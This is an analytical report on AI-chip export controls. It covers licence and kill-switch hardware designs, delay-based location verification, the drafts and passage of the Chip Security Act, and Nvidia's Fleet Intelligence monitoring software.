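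In *Part III* of a series on flexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider how two groups of countries that distrust each other could share the design. Each group could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and every device would contain both. If their outputs ever differed, the device would lock. A hidden flaw in one processor would then be of little use to its maker, because exploiting it would make the outputs differ. The device might also have two enclosures, one inside the other, each made by a different group. They think the duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from, say, 5 to 10 percent.

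This protects well against secret permissions but less well against sabotage, because if either processor can cause a mismatch, either side may be able to stop the other's chips. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger if each side makes the protections for the other's chips. They consider that arrangement promising for enclosures but probably not for guarantee processors, since the maker could restrict its rival's chips by building a deliberate flaw into the licence mechanism.

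Ansari also describes a design by Petrie that spreads the licence check across the chip. Thousands of small security blocks would each verify the licence and control some essential part of the chip. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use less than 0.5 percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks instead of one processor, although no single enclosure would protect them all.

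### How long development would take

Petrie estimated in 2024 that a firmware-only proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version about six, with deployment possible within a year. Firmware-only licensing needs protected memory, firmware verification and a barrier against reinstalling older versions, since an owner could otherwise go back to firmware that doesn't require a licence. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three, but they don't show how much of its protected memory is free.

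CNAS expected leading chip companies to need between 18 months and four years to develop its hardened module. Ansari cites another estimate, by Aarne and colleagues, that it would take four years for enough chips in use to have such mechanisms. Aarne and Petrie expect that a basic version of flexHEGs could spread relatively quickly, but that a very high level of assurance would take longer.

The period in the shorter CNAS estimate would have ended in mid-2025 if the companies had started at once. In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip metering as a plausible idea without a working prototype, although the H100 already has counters for operations, data transfers and power. Engineers designed those counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

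The firmware version is quicker mainly because it could also cover chips already sold, but only if their owners install it. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of favourable treatment for future purchases. That would persuade a data centre that plans to buy more Nvidia chips, but it would do little about the several hundred thousand chips that smugglers have probably already taken to China, because their owners have no reason to install the update.

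### Proposals to make the checks compulsory

CNAS would put the security features on all the most powerful chips but wouldn't necessarily use them immediately. In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants stricter rules for the next generation of chips. Governments could require new chips to attest securely to their location to function, using a tamper-resistant mechanism that is always on. Barnett argues that if owners can turn the mechanism off, it can't show that a chip isn't running somewhere unauthorised.

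The aim is to keep open the option of limiting AI development later. Barnett thinks that if chips spread widely without such a mechanism, tracing them may be practically impossible, so governments should act before they know whether they will need it. This is a reasonable argument for building the feature early, but a less persuasive one for keeping it on everywhere, since that would burden every isolated network for a benefit that may never be needed.

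In May 2025, Reuters reported that US Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, planned to introduce a bill within weeks that would cover tracking chips' locations and stopping unlicensed chips from starting up. The pending Chip Security Act, by contrast, would ban kill switches.

### What a diverted chip would be worth

The main argument for disabling chips is that it makes them much less valuable to smugglers. A chip that would otherwise run for five years might be worth very little if its licence expired after a week. Officials could disable the chip by not renewing its licence, without having to find it or get permission to visit the data centre.

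Even a 90-day licence would remove most of a diverted chip's value, because the buyer would get only about 5 percent of a five-year working life. The effect on training would be smaller, since 90 days can be enough for a large training run. Long licences are therefore better suited to making smuggling unprofitable than to halting a dangerous project in an emergency.

Licensing could also affect chips that stay where they are. If a data centre in Malaysia rented its chips to a forbidden Chinese customer, a regulator that learned of the customer could refuse to renew the chips' licences. The regulator would need to learn this from another source, because a meter that counts clock cycles does not show who is using the chip.

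### Mistaken shutdowns

The same power would be harmful if the regulator or its software made a mistake. If a data centre renewed the licences of 20,000 chips every week and one renewal in 100,000 failed by mistake, about ten chips a year would stop working. That may be manageable, but errors in location checks tend to affect many chips at once. All 20,000 probably share an internet connection, so one badly routed cable could make every chip fail its check.

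In reply, Petrie suggests storing several licences on each chip, so that a late renewal needn't interrupt its work. The regulator could also issue enough licences to reduce the burden on owners and still be able to stop chips in an emergency. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a milder penalty, in which an unlicensed chip runs at reduced capacity. These replies are fairly strong for export enforcement. With 90 days of licences in reserve, an honest owner would usually have time to correct a mistake, and a smuggler would gain little. A regulator that wanted to stop chips within days would have to accept more wrongful shutdowns.

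### Attackers and distrustful governments

An attacker who stole the regulator's private key could forge licences for any chip. To prevent this, Petrie suggests requiring several regulators, or a fraction of them such as two-thirds, to sign each licence. An attacker could also block renewals, which could eventually stop thousands of chips, but stored licences give the regulator time to repair the system.

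If all three regulators must sign a licence, a forger needs three keys, but any one regulator can block every renewal. Requiring only two signatures means that no regulator can block a renewal alone, but a forger then needs only two keys. Rival governments would probably care more about blocking than forgery. China has already accused Nvidia of building backdoors into its chips, and a licence that depends on a US regulator would confirm part of that fear even if the system had no secret access.

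CNAS replies that operating licences require neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors. A published design could convince a buyer of this. But the licence is openly a means of control, so the buyer would still depend on the regulator's goodwill. If several governments shared the signing of licences, the buyer would be less dependent on any one of them, but the United States would have less control over its own exports.

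### Buyers who might choose other suppliers

Foreign companies may prefer a chip that no US official can disable, even if it is slower. CNAS responds that a few allied countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips, so they could ensure that every cutting-edge chip has the mechanism. It also argues that licensing would allow narrower export controls. In return for added security features, the government could promise chip companies future access to foreign markets, for example by agreeing not to extend controls to new countries. In a later primer, CNAS (2024) argues that more precise restrictions would reduce the risk of "de-Americanization", in which supply chains move away from US companies.

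*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* also proposes rewarding security by expanding controls only for less secure chips. This could appeal to a buyer who would otherwise get no chips. A company in a country that can already buy freely would get the restrictions without the reward, unless it believed that Washington was about to tighten the rules. The first CNAS answer also depends on the alternatives remaining much worse. The better Chinese chips become, the easier it would be for buyers to refuse a licensed one.

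### Owners who tamper with their chips

Because the owner has the chip, they can try to open it, tamper with the meter or disable the part that halts it. Petrie concedes that the firmware version is vulnerable to physical attacks, but argues that delicate work on thousands of chips would be expensive and unreliable. The chip could also cancel its remaining allowance if its meters gave different readings.

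Whether this is enough depends on how much an attack costs. If an attack cost $5,000 per chip and ruined one in ten, a smuggler who bought chips for $30,000 each would pay about $39,000 per working chip. Many buyers would accept that. Exploiting a software flaw could be cheaper, because one attack might work on every chip with that firmware. Chipmakers could fix the flaw and require the update before renewing a licence, but an owner who had already bypassed the licence wouldn't need to renew. Petrie and CNAS both recommend paying outside researchers to look for such flaws first.

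CNAS distinguishes between owners who would spend little on cheating, those who would spend heavily but want to avoid being caught, and those who don't care if they are caught. It proposes starting with tamper-evident chips, which show lasting signs of interference, and working towards tamper-proof ones. Ansari considers tamper evidence the right standard, by analogy with the IAEA's inspections. That standard suits a treaty under which inspectors regularly examine declared chips, but no American inspector will see the signs of tampering on a chip smuggled into a Chinese data centre. To make that chip worthless, the licence mechanism has to survive the attack or destroy the chip.

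## The Chip Security Act and earlier legal requirements

Few customers want chips that can be used to monitor them, so chipmakers have little commercial reason to add location checks or licences. Since 2025, US officials and legislators have considered changing this by making exporting easier for sellers of verifiable chips or by requiring every exporter to use some form of verification. The Chip Security Act, which was close to becoming law in December 2026, mainly takes the second approach but lets the Commerce Department decide what form the verification should take.

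### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have extended US controls on AI chips to most of the world. One of its authorisations required companies to show that chips had not moved, and the rule named delay-based checks as a way to do this. A company that couldn't run such checks could in principle still have applied for an ordinary export licence.

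In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and intended to rescind it. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former congressman, praises this as a step away from controls that had encouraged Chinese competitors. Because BIS never enforced the rule, nobody found out what it would have accepted as proof that a chip had not moved, or how many honest data centres would have failed the check.

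### Market access as a reward

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, the 2025 proposal to expand controls only for less secure chips, would make verification a commercial advantage. If the government restricted chip sales to Thailand, a company whose chips had a feature confirming that they were still in Thailand would keep its access to that market, while a competitor without this feature would need licences. The chipmaker would pay for the engineering and have a reason to do it quickly. It would also have a reason to argue for an easy test, so the government would need to set the standard itself.

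The reward depends on export controls tightening for everyone else. BIS tightened them in November 2026, but the exemption for buyers with a US parent is based on ownership and paperwork, and gives chipmakers no new reason to make their chips verifiable.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern, but it creates no legal duty. Supporters of the Chip Security Act rely on the plan, and in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), two of them present the bill as carrying it out. That reading is generous, because the plan recommended only exploring the technology, while the bill would require exporters to use it or a substitute. The administration had not endorsed the bill by November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers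 push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

### The bill of May 2025

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster as the leading Democrat. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsors the Senate companion, according to FDD Action (2026), which backs the bill.

The original text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) defines the chips it covers by their export classification. It covers chips classified as 3A090 or 3A001.z, computers classified as 4A090 or 4A003.z, and products that contain them. It also covers any similar categories that replace these. BIS uses these codes for chips above certain performance levels and the machines built around them.

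Commerce would have had 180 days from the law's enactment to require that every covered product be "outfitted with" location verification mechanisms before it was exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A mechanism could use software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and the bill didn't list acceptable methods. The techniques had to be feasible and appropriate on the day the law took effect, so Commerce could not have required technology that didn't yet exist.

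The duty to report diversion had the same 180-day deadline. Anyone with an export licence or other authorisation would have had to tell BIS promptly if they received credible information that a chip was not at the location given in the application, had gone to a different user, or had been the target of tampering.

In a second stage, Commerce would have assessed additional mechanisms within a year, including ways to verify what work a chip is doing and to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. It would then have had up to two years to require any it considered appropriate. The May bill did not exclude kill switches, so this stage could have led to a requirement that chips stop working after diversion.

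The bill also provided a basis for a chip registry. It allowed, but did not require, Commerce to keep a record of each covered product's location and current end user and to make exporters supply the information.

### The draft substitute of July 2025

A draft dated 15 July 2025, also from the U.S. House of Representatives, made the bill much easier for industry to accept. It kept the four export categories but let Commerce narrow them to products marketed for AI data centres. This matters because classifications based on performance can also catch powerful gaming cards. The draft also gave examples of mechanisms that would count:

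- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the buyer's approved destination;
- periodic certifications by a US-headquartered company or its subsidiary that all its covered chips are accounted for, provided Commerce finds that the company keeps them under continuous and sufficiently secure control;
- delay-based checks through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware;
- any other method that Commerce decides can verify a chip's location with significant confidence.

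The second option would suit a large American cloud company with data centres abroad. It is not strictly location verification, because Commerce would rely on the owner's word, although only for owners whose control of their chips it had accepted. The draft said that chips must be "secured by" a mechanism instead of "outfitted with" one, because the wider list included audits, which can't be fitted to a chip.

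The draft doubled the main deadlines. Exporters would have a year instead of 180 days before the first mechanisms and the reporting duty became compulsory, and Commerce would have two years instead of one to assess further mechanisms. The report to Congress on that assessment was still due after one year, presumably by mistake. If Commerce found a better mechanism, it could encourage companies to adopt it by processing their export licences faster, which is a little like conditional controls.

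The draft also added a clause saying that the Act did not direct Commerce to require any mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing makes a device stop working outside a set area.) The clause also covered location checks built into the hardware and anything that would undermine a chip's cybersecurity. Foundries such as TSMC would have no duties unless they also designed the chips.

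The Act's clause on kill switches prevents anyone from reading the Act as an order to require them. It does not stop a chipmaker from adding one or Commerce from trying to require one under other powers. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, overstates the clause's effect when it tells critics that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches.

Another addition would require Commerce to compare foreign AI chips with American ones every year and allow it to issue a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. If such a rule failed to deal with large volumes of foreign chips that undermined the Act's goals, Commerce could waive the Act's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice. American companies would then no longer have to sell tracked chips in competition with untracked foreign ones.

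### What the House committee approved

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. Bloomberg Law reported a voice vote that day, but FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*, and Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* both give a recorded vote of 42–0.

The committee's text keeps the one-year deadline for the first mechanisms, according to the main provisions quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The check has a narrower purpose than in the May bill. A mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern". An exporter therefore doesn't have to show exactly where a chip is, and one fast reply from the chip to a landmark in Singapore could be enough to show that it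 isn't in China.

The committee's version widened the reporting duty. Under the May bill, an exporter would have had to report credible information that something had gone wrong. The committee's version would require Commerce to issue a rule within a year requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A chip that stops responding would probably not have triggered a report under the May bill, but it would under the committee's version if the exporter relied on delay checks.

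The same duty would have much less effect with audits. If an inspector visits a Malaysian data centre once a year and the owner sells 500 chips the following week, the audits would not detect the sale until the next visit. The duty's effect therefore depends largely on which methods Commerce accepts and how often it requires them.

| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee version |
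|---|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Four export categories of chips and computers, plus their successors | The same, but Commerce may limit them to products for AI data centres | "Covered" products, which the Congressional Budget Office describes as advanced AI chips |
| Accepted methods | Any software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanism that implements location verification | Audits, certification by US-headquartered operators, delay-based checks, others that Commerce approves | About four options, including audits, company certifications and delay-based checks |
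| First mechanisms compulsory | Within 180 days | Within one year | Within one year |
| Duty to report | On credible information of a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering; within 180 days | The same; within one year | When a mechanism fails to rule out diversion, including through tampering; rule due within one year |
| Further mechanisms | Assessment within one year; compulsory within two more if appropriate | Assessment within two years; compulsory within two more if appropriate | Assessment within two years; Commerce may require them within two more |
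| Kill switches | No exclusion | Act does not direct Commerce to require them | CAIS Action Fund quotes the July exclusion as part of the bill |

Under the Chip Security Act, an exporter might never have to track the location of its chips if the Commerce Department accepted audits or company certifications for all its customers. But news reports often describe the bill as a tracking mandate. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, for example, says that chipmakers would have to track the location of their processors.

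### Through Congress with the defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year, so legislators often attach other bills to it. In late June 2026, Huizenga submitted a revised text of the bill as an amendment to the NDAA (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It kept the one-year deadline and the focus on diversion to destinations of concern, but changed the qualification on how much verification Commerce must demand, which in the March version was "to the maximum extent practicable".

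The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. That bill had no comparable chip provisions, as Kasanmascheff notes in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

The Senate was the more promising route. *Tech* (2026), a news item reposted on Sen. Jim Banks' website, reported in July that a package of amendments to the Senate defence bill would include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over chip exports, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The Senate had just failed to open debate on the defence bill because Democrats objected to its cost and to the war with Iran. In November The Korea Times described the three bills as already part of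 the Senate version, but on 23 November Kasanmascheff still called the Senate's chip provisions a proposed amendment.

Foster said that by then scrutiny of Nvidia's relationship with Megaspeed had increased his colleagues' support for the bill, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026).

The latest account is Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (4 December 2026). Unnamed people familiar with the negotiations told her that House and Senate leaders had agreed to put all three bills in the final defence package. The last legislator whose consent they needed, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, gave it on 3 December. The sources said that the bills had changed little and that leaders could release the package within days.

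The Chip Security Act was therefore likely to become law, but both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. Eastland describes the Act as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that exporters would still have a choice of methods. The Act would still leave diverted chips working. Infobae points out that it would only help officials find such chips, and that Foster plans a separate licensing bill for 2027.

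### Whether the requirements are feasible

In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents US chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill, calling its chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The bill's sponsors had said since May 2025 that the technology already existed.

Foster later said that Nvidia had privately agreed with the sponsors. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises his interview with MIT Technology Review, Nvidia representatives answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". This is weak evidence by itself, because Foster is a cosponsor of the bill, he says Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond when asked to confirm his account. But Nvidia's later conduct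 supports him. CBS News reported that on 30 November the company announced that some foreign cloud companies would have to use Nvidia's own location software.

The bill's text is a better reply to the SIA. It requires only techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect, and it allows audits, which are neither new nor untested. If every remote method failed, Commerce could still require inspections. But delay-based checks are indeed untested at the scale of Nvidia's exports, and using them on every exported chip within a year could expose problems that the small published experiments did not reveal.

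Companies that sell tracking technology are more confident. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* (Perlo, 2026) reports that a group of firms that track international shipments of sensitive technology wrote in support of the bill in June 2026. GeoComply, a location-technology company, had already urged Congress to pass the bill in its paper *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology* (2026). These companies know the technology well, but they would also gain customers from a law that requires location checks or monitoring. The SIA's members have the opposite interest, because they would probably bear much of the cost. An independent trial with published error rates would be more useful than either side's assurances.

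Shipment trackers could help with the period that delay checks miss, after a chip leaves the factory and before someone plugs it in. In the Supermicro case, a tracker in the original packaging might have shown that the servers had left the approved route, or at least that somebody had removed the packaging. It would not show where a chip went after it was installed.

### New security weaknesses

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours limited government, warns that the required mechanisms could create new security weaknesses. Nvidia summarises its position as "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund replies that the bill's supporters don't want these either, and points to the exclusion clause.

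That clause mostly addresses the fear that a foreign government or a criminal could switch off thousands of chips at once. Ordinary programming errors are harder to rule out by law. Delay checks need firmware that responds to messages from outside the data centre, and a flaw in that firmware could give an attacker a way in.

The early texts required Commerce to study whether further mechanisms might introduce new vulnerabilities, but did not require the same study of the first mechanisms, which exporters would have to use sooner. The July draft's wording on cybersecurity partly fills this gap. The choice of methods also helps, because a bank or government laboratory that objects to new firmware could ask Commerce to accept audits instead.

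### Cost and scale

Other critics say tracking would be unworkable at scale. False alarms would probably cause most of the trouble. At the 5 percent error rate that Sheng and colleagues measured, about 5,000 of 100,000 chips at their declared locations would fail a delay check. Under the March version, each failure would lead to a report to BIS unless the exporter resolved it in time.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects the Act to add work for ten full-time employees at BIS. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the cost at $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Those ten employees would also write the regulations, process licence applications and prepare reports for Congress. If they received a separate report for each of the 5,000 failures, each employee would have 500 to handle.

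The reports would tend to come in groups, because chips in the same data centre usually fail together, and one explanation could cover a whole group. The bill also allows time for repairs, which would eliminate many other reports. Scale therefore looks like a manageable problem for delay checks in large data centres, but a more serious one for scattered buyers with a few servers each. Audits have a similar weakness, since inspecting eight chips in person costs almost as much as inspecting eight thousand.

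CBO found that the bill's private-sector mandate would cost less than the legal threshold of $214 million a year. That estimate covers only the duty of companies without export licences to give Commerce information on request. CBO doesn't count conditions attached to an export licence as mandates, so the estimate leaves out the location checks and audits and doesn't show that companies would pay little overall.

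### Customers who might look elsewhere

The Townhall article objects on commercial grounds. In 1998 Congress put commercial communications satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies may have helped China improve its rockets. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of US controls. The author, who voted for that law, fears the three chip bills would have the same effect and points to Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

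The satellite case is a good warning about export controls in general, but it applies less closely to the Chip Security Act. The 1998 law made satellites much harder to sell abroad, whereas the bill would add a location check to chips that exporters could otherwise still ship. Huawei's sales in China are also weak evidence of how customers in Malaysia or the Gulf would act, because those customers can buy American chips and would have to decide whether a location check was reason enough to choose slower ones. However, CBO expects BIS to refuse more export licences under the Act, so some sales would be lost.

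The bill's sponsors predict the opposite. All the 2025 texts state that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to more countries. Commerce would have to include any recommendations for such changes in its annual reports, but the texts do not require it to relax any controls. Chipmakers would therefore face the costs first, with no guarantee of the benefits.

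### Predictable inspections and slow deadlines

Some people who want chips tracked think the bill is too weak. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, objects that the committee's text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. The Supermicro case supports her objection, since the accused allegedly had time to prepare dummy servers. However, the text doesn't forbid surprise visits, and Commerce could require them in its regulations. Ideally the regulations would also say that the auditor, not the owner, chooses which chips to inspect.

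Rehman also objects to the timeline. If the Act became law in December 2026, exporters might not have to use any mechanism until December 2027. Commerce could then take until December 2028 to assess better ones and until December 2030 to require them. Under the May 2025 bill, these dates would have been June 2027, December 2027 and December 2029. The second stage has also become optional, because the committee's text says Commerce "may" require the better mechanisms where the May bill said "shall".

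She suspects that pressure from industry, mainly the SIA, caused the delays. That is plausible, since Huizenga said the bill had benefited from industry feedback, but the July 2025 draft already had the one-year deadline, eight months before the SIA's statement of March 2026. There is also a practical case for the longer period, since six months would have been very short for Commerce to write the required rule, consult the public and three other departments, and give companies time to set up landmarks or hire auditors. Four years is harder to defend for the second stage, because data centres may replace many of their chips in that time.

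Commerce could act before the deadlines, and Rehman urges Americans to press it to do so. She also wants the record of chip locations and end users to be mandatory, because it would help current enforcement and could later help verify a treaty. The record has been optional since the first version of the bill. Without it, BIS would receive reports of chips that failed their checks but might not have a complete list of the chips that should have been checked.

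## Nvidia's own location software

The Chip Security Act would leave exporters some choice of method, and Nvidia already has a system, Fleet Intelligence, that might qualify. It monitors GPUs in data centres and can estimate which country they are in. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional management tool. A year later, under pressure from Congress, Nvidia told some foreign cloud companies they would have to use it.

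### What the customer installs

The operator of a data centre installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. The agent takes readings such as temperature, power use, workload and errors, and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The operator views the readings on a dashboard, either for all its GPUs or for one "compute zone", a group of servers enrolled at the same location. Nvidia (2026) describes the agent in a technical post from May, when the service became generally available.

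The service also checks the GPUs by attestation every day or whenever the operator asks. Each GPU signs measurements of its firmware and settings, and the agent forwards them to Nvidia's attestation service, which compares them with the values expected from genuine firmware and returns a pass or a fail.

The agent is read-only, so Nvidia cannot use it to change a server's settings. Jacobs writes in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the agent cannot disable a GPU either.

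Most of these functions have little to do with smuggling. On the overview page of its documentation, Nvidia presents the service as a way to monitor inventory, integrity and health, and does not mention export controls. This could help adoption, because the agent is useful to honest operators and the service is free. Lambda, a US cloud company that tried the service early, says its alerts catch both failures and early warning signs. A landmark network that only checked locations would give operators much less reason to cooperate.

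### How it estimates a location

Nvidia's technical post does not explain how the service locates a chip. The best account comes from an Nvidia official, who said in December 2025 that the software estimates a chip's location from the communication delay to servers run by Nvidia, according to TRT World. This is delay-based verification, with Nvidia operating the landmarks. Infobae reports that Nvidia also confirmed to Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

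None of these accounts gives an error rate or the locations of Nvidia's servers. The locations matter because a server in Tokyo, for example, could not show that a chip was in Kuala Lumpur rather than Shenzhen. Shenzhen is closer to Tokyo, so an owner there could delay the replies to make the chip seem farther away.

The accounts also leave open whether the GPU itself signs the reply that Nvidia times. If Nvidia times only the server, an owner could leave the server in Kuala Lumpur, forward the daily attestation request to a GPU in Shenzhen, and pass both checks.

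### Supported chips and access to the data

Fleet Intelligence covers only data-centre GPUs, and its attestation works on only some of them. In December 2025 Nvidia was exploring support for two older generations, Hopper and Ampere. By May 2026 it had added Hopper, but without attestation, according to its list of supported chips.

| Generation | Examples | Monitoring | Attestation through Fleet Intelligence |
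|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | A100 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Hopper | H100, H200 | Yes | No |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | Yes | Yes |
| Vera Rubin | The generation after Blackwell | Yes | Yes |

The gap for Hopper is surprising, since the H100 supports attestation. Nvidia developed that feature for confidential computing, but the installation guide says that Fleet Intelligence's attestation applies to systems that are not in confidential-computing mode. This difference may explain the gap.

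The operator can see a chip's location through the dashboard, but it is less clear whether Nvidia can. Jacobs writes that Nvidia can see when its chips appear in regions where they are not permitted. But the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer who uses the software. Since the readings go to Nvidia's own cloud, the limit on Nvidia's access is presumably in the terms of service or the settings, and Nvidia could change either.

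### China's accusation and Nvidia's denial

At the end of July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. According to the press report *Nvidia warns of disaster*, the regulator raised "serious security issues" and claimed that US AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown functions in Nvidia's chips.

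The regulator may have been thinking of claims like Foster's. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* (May 2025), he said that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts agreed. But a chip can contain the parts for a location check without reporting its location to anyone.

Nvidia replied in August, in English and Chinese, that its products had no backdoors, which are hidden ways around normal security controls. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that a kill switch would help hackers by creating a single point of failure. It compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a US encryption chip from 1993 that gave the government a way to read messages. Security researchers found fundamental flaws in the chip, and its existence made users trust such systems less.

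The statement was also aimed at Washington. In the same week, Michael Kratsios, a White House official, confirmed that the government was discussing software or physical changes to chips for better location tracking, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* took the statement as a rejection of hardware tracking as well as kill switches. But Nvidia objected only to permanent features outside the user's control, and contrasted them with optional software such as a phone's "find my phone" feature. This left room for a location tool that customers chose to install.

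### From an optional tool to a requirement

For much of 2025 Nvidia also denied there was a smuggling problem. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Transformer reported. He added that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, according to a news item that the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) reposted. The weight is a poor argument, because smugglers can move the servers separately.

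Nvidia announced its monitoring software in December 2025 and described it as "opt-in" and "customer-installed". Jacobs thought it unlikely to do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to use it.

Foster's account of his private talks with Nvidia suggests that the company was more confident than its public statements implied, but Nvidia has not confirmed the account. Infobae adds that Foster never asked why the company did not adopt tracking voluntarily. Nvidia avoided the question when MIT Technology Review contacted it in early October 2026, and called the diversion found so far insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already had. That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's list of public allegations, though many of them are unproven.

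Fleet Intelligence makes Foster's account more believable. By December 2025, Nvidia could apparently estimate which country a chip was in if the customer cooperated. This does not show that the software would work if the customer tried to fake the chip's location.

In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to enrol in Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia partners. Partners get a public endorsement and preferred access to chips. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia had not said whether existing partners would also have to enrol.

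On 30 November Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reports that the software would let export officials audit the chips and already covered more than 100,000 of them. CBS News reports that Nvidia will also visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there. The Standard called Nvidia's new openness to export limits a notable shift for a company that had long resisted tighter controls.

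TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say how it would verify locations in audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also did not disclose any penalties for companies that refuse.

The requirement also weakens Nvidia's answer to China. The 2025 statement defended software that customers were free to refuse, but some customers must now install a tool whose results US officials can audit. Chinese engineers can still read the agent's published code and confirm that it contains no off switch, but buyers who object to being tracked may not care that the tracking is disclosed.

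### What Huang told Congress

Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 and no longer denied the smuggling. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *I need to be more careful* (2026). He called the supply chain "complicated and vast". He attributed the problem to "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

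He also said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). His own description of the supply chain shows a difficulty with this, because the agent runs only at the end of the chain, after someone has installed the server. If a reseller sends the server to China first, nobody has to install the agent. Nvidia would notice that the agent was missing only if it expected that server at a particular site, and it may not know who the final customer is.

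The senators were particularly interested in Megaspeed. About a month earlier, Huang had said that Nvidia had studied Megaspeed's GPUs and "counted every one". Senator Elizabeth Warren told him this was a lie, citing reports that some of the chips had turned up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang testified that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating. Nvidia could have counted every GPU at the sites it visited without locating the roughly 50,000 others that Megaspeed reportedly imported.

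Huang also said that Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after the company blocked some inspections. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* dates this to June 2025. Stopping sales penalized Megaspeed but did not help locate the chips it had already received.

### What a dishonest customer could hide

Fleet Intelligence would have made such a gap easier to find if all of Megaspeed's GPUs had been Blackwell chips with the agent installed. Those still in its data centres would have attested every day. The missing 50,000 would have stopped attesting, unless someone relayed their signatures from elsewhere, and Nvidia could have asked Megaspeed to account for them.

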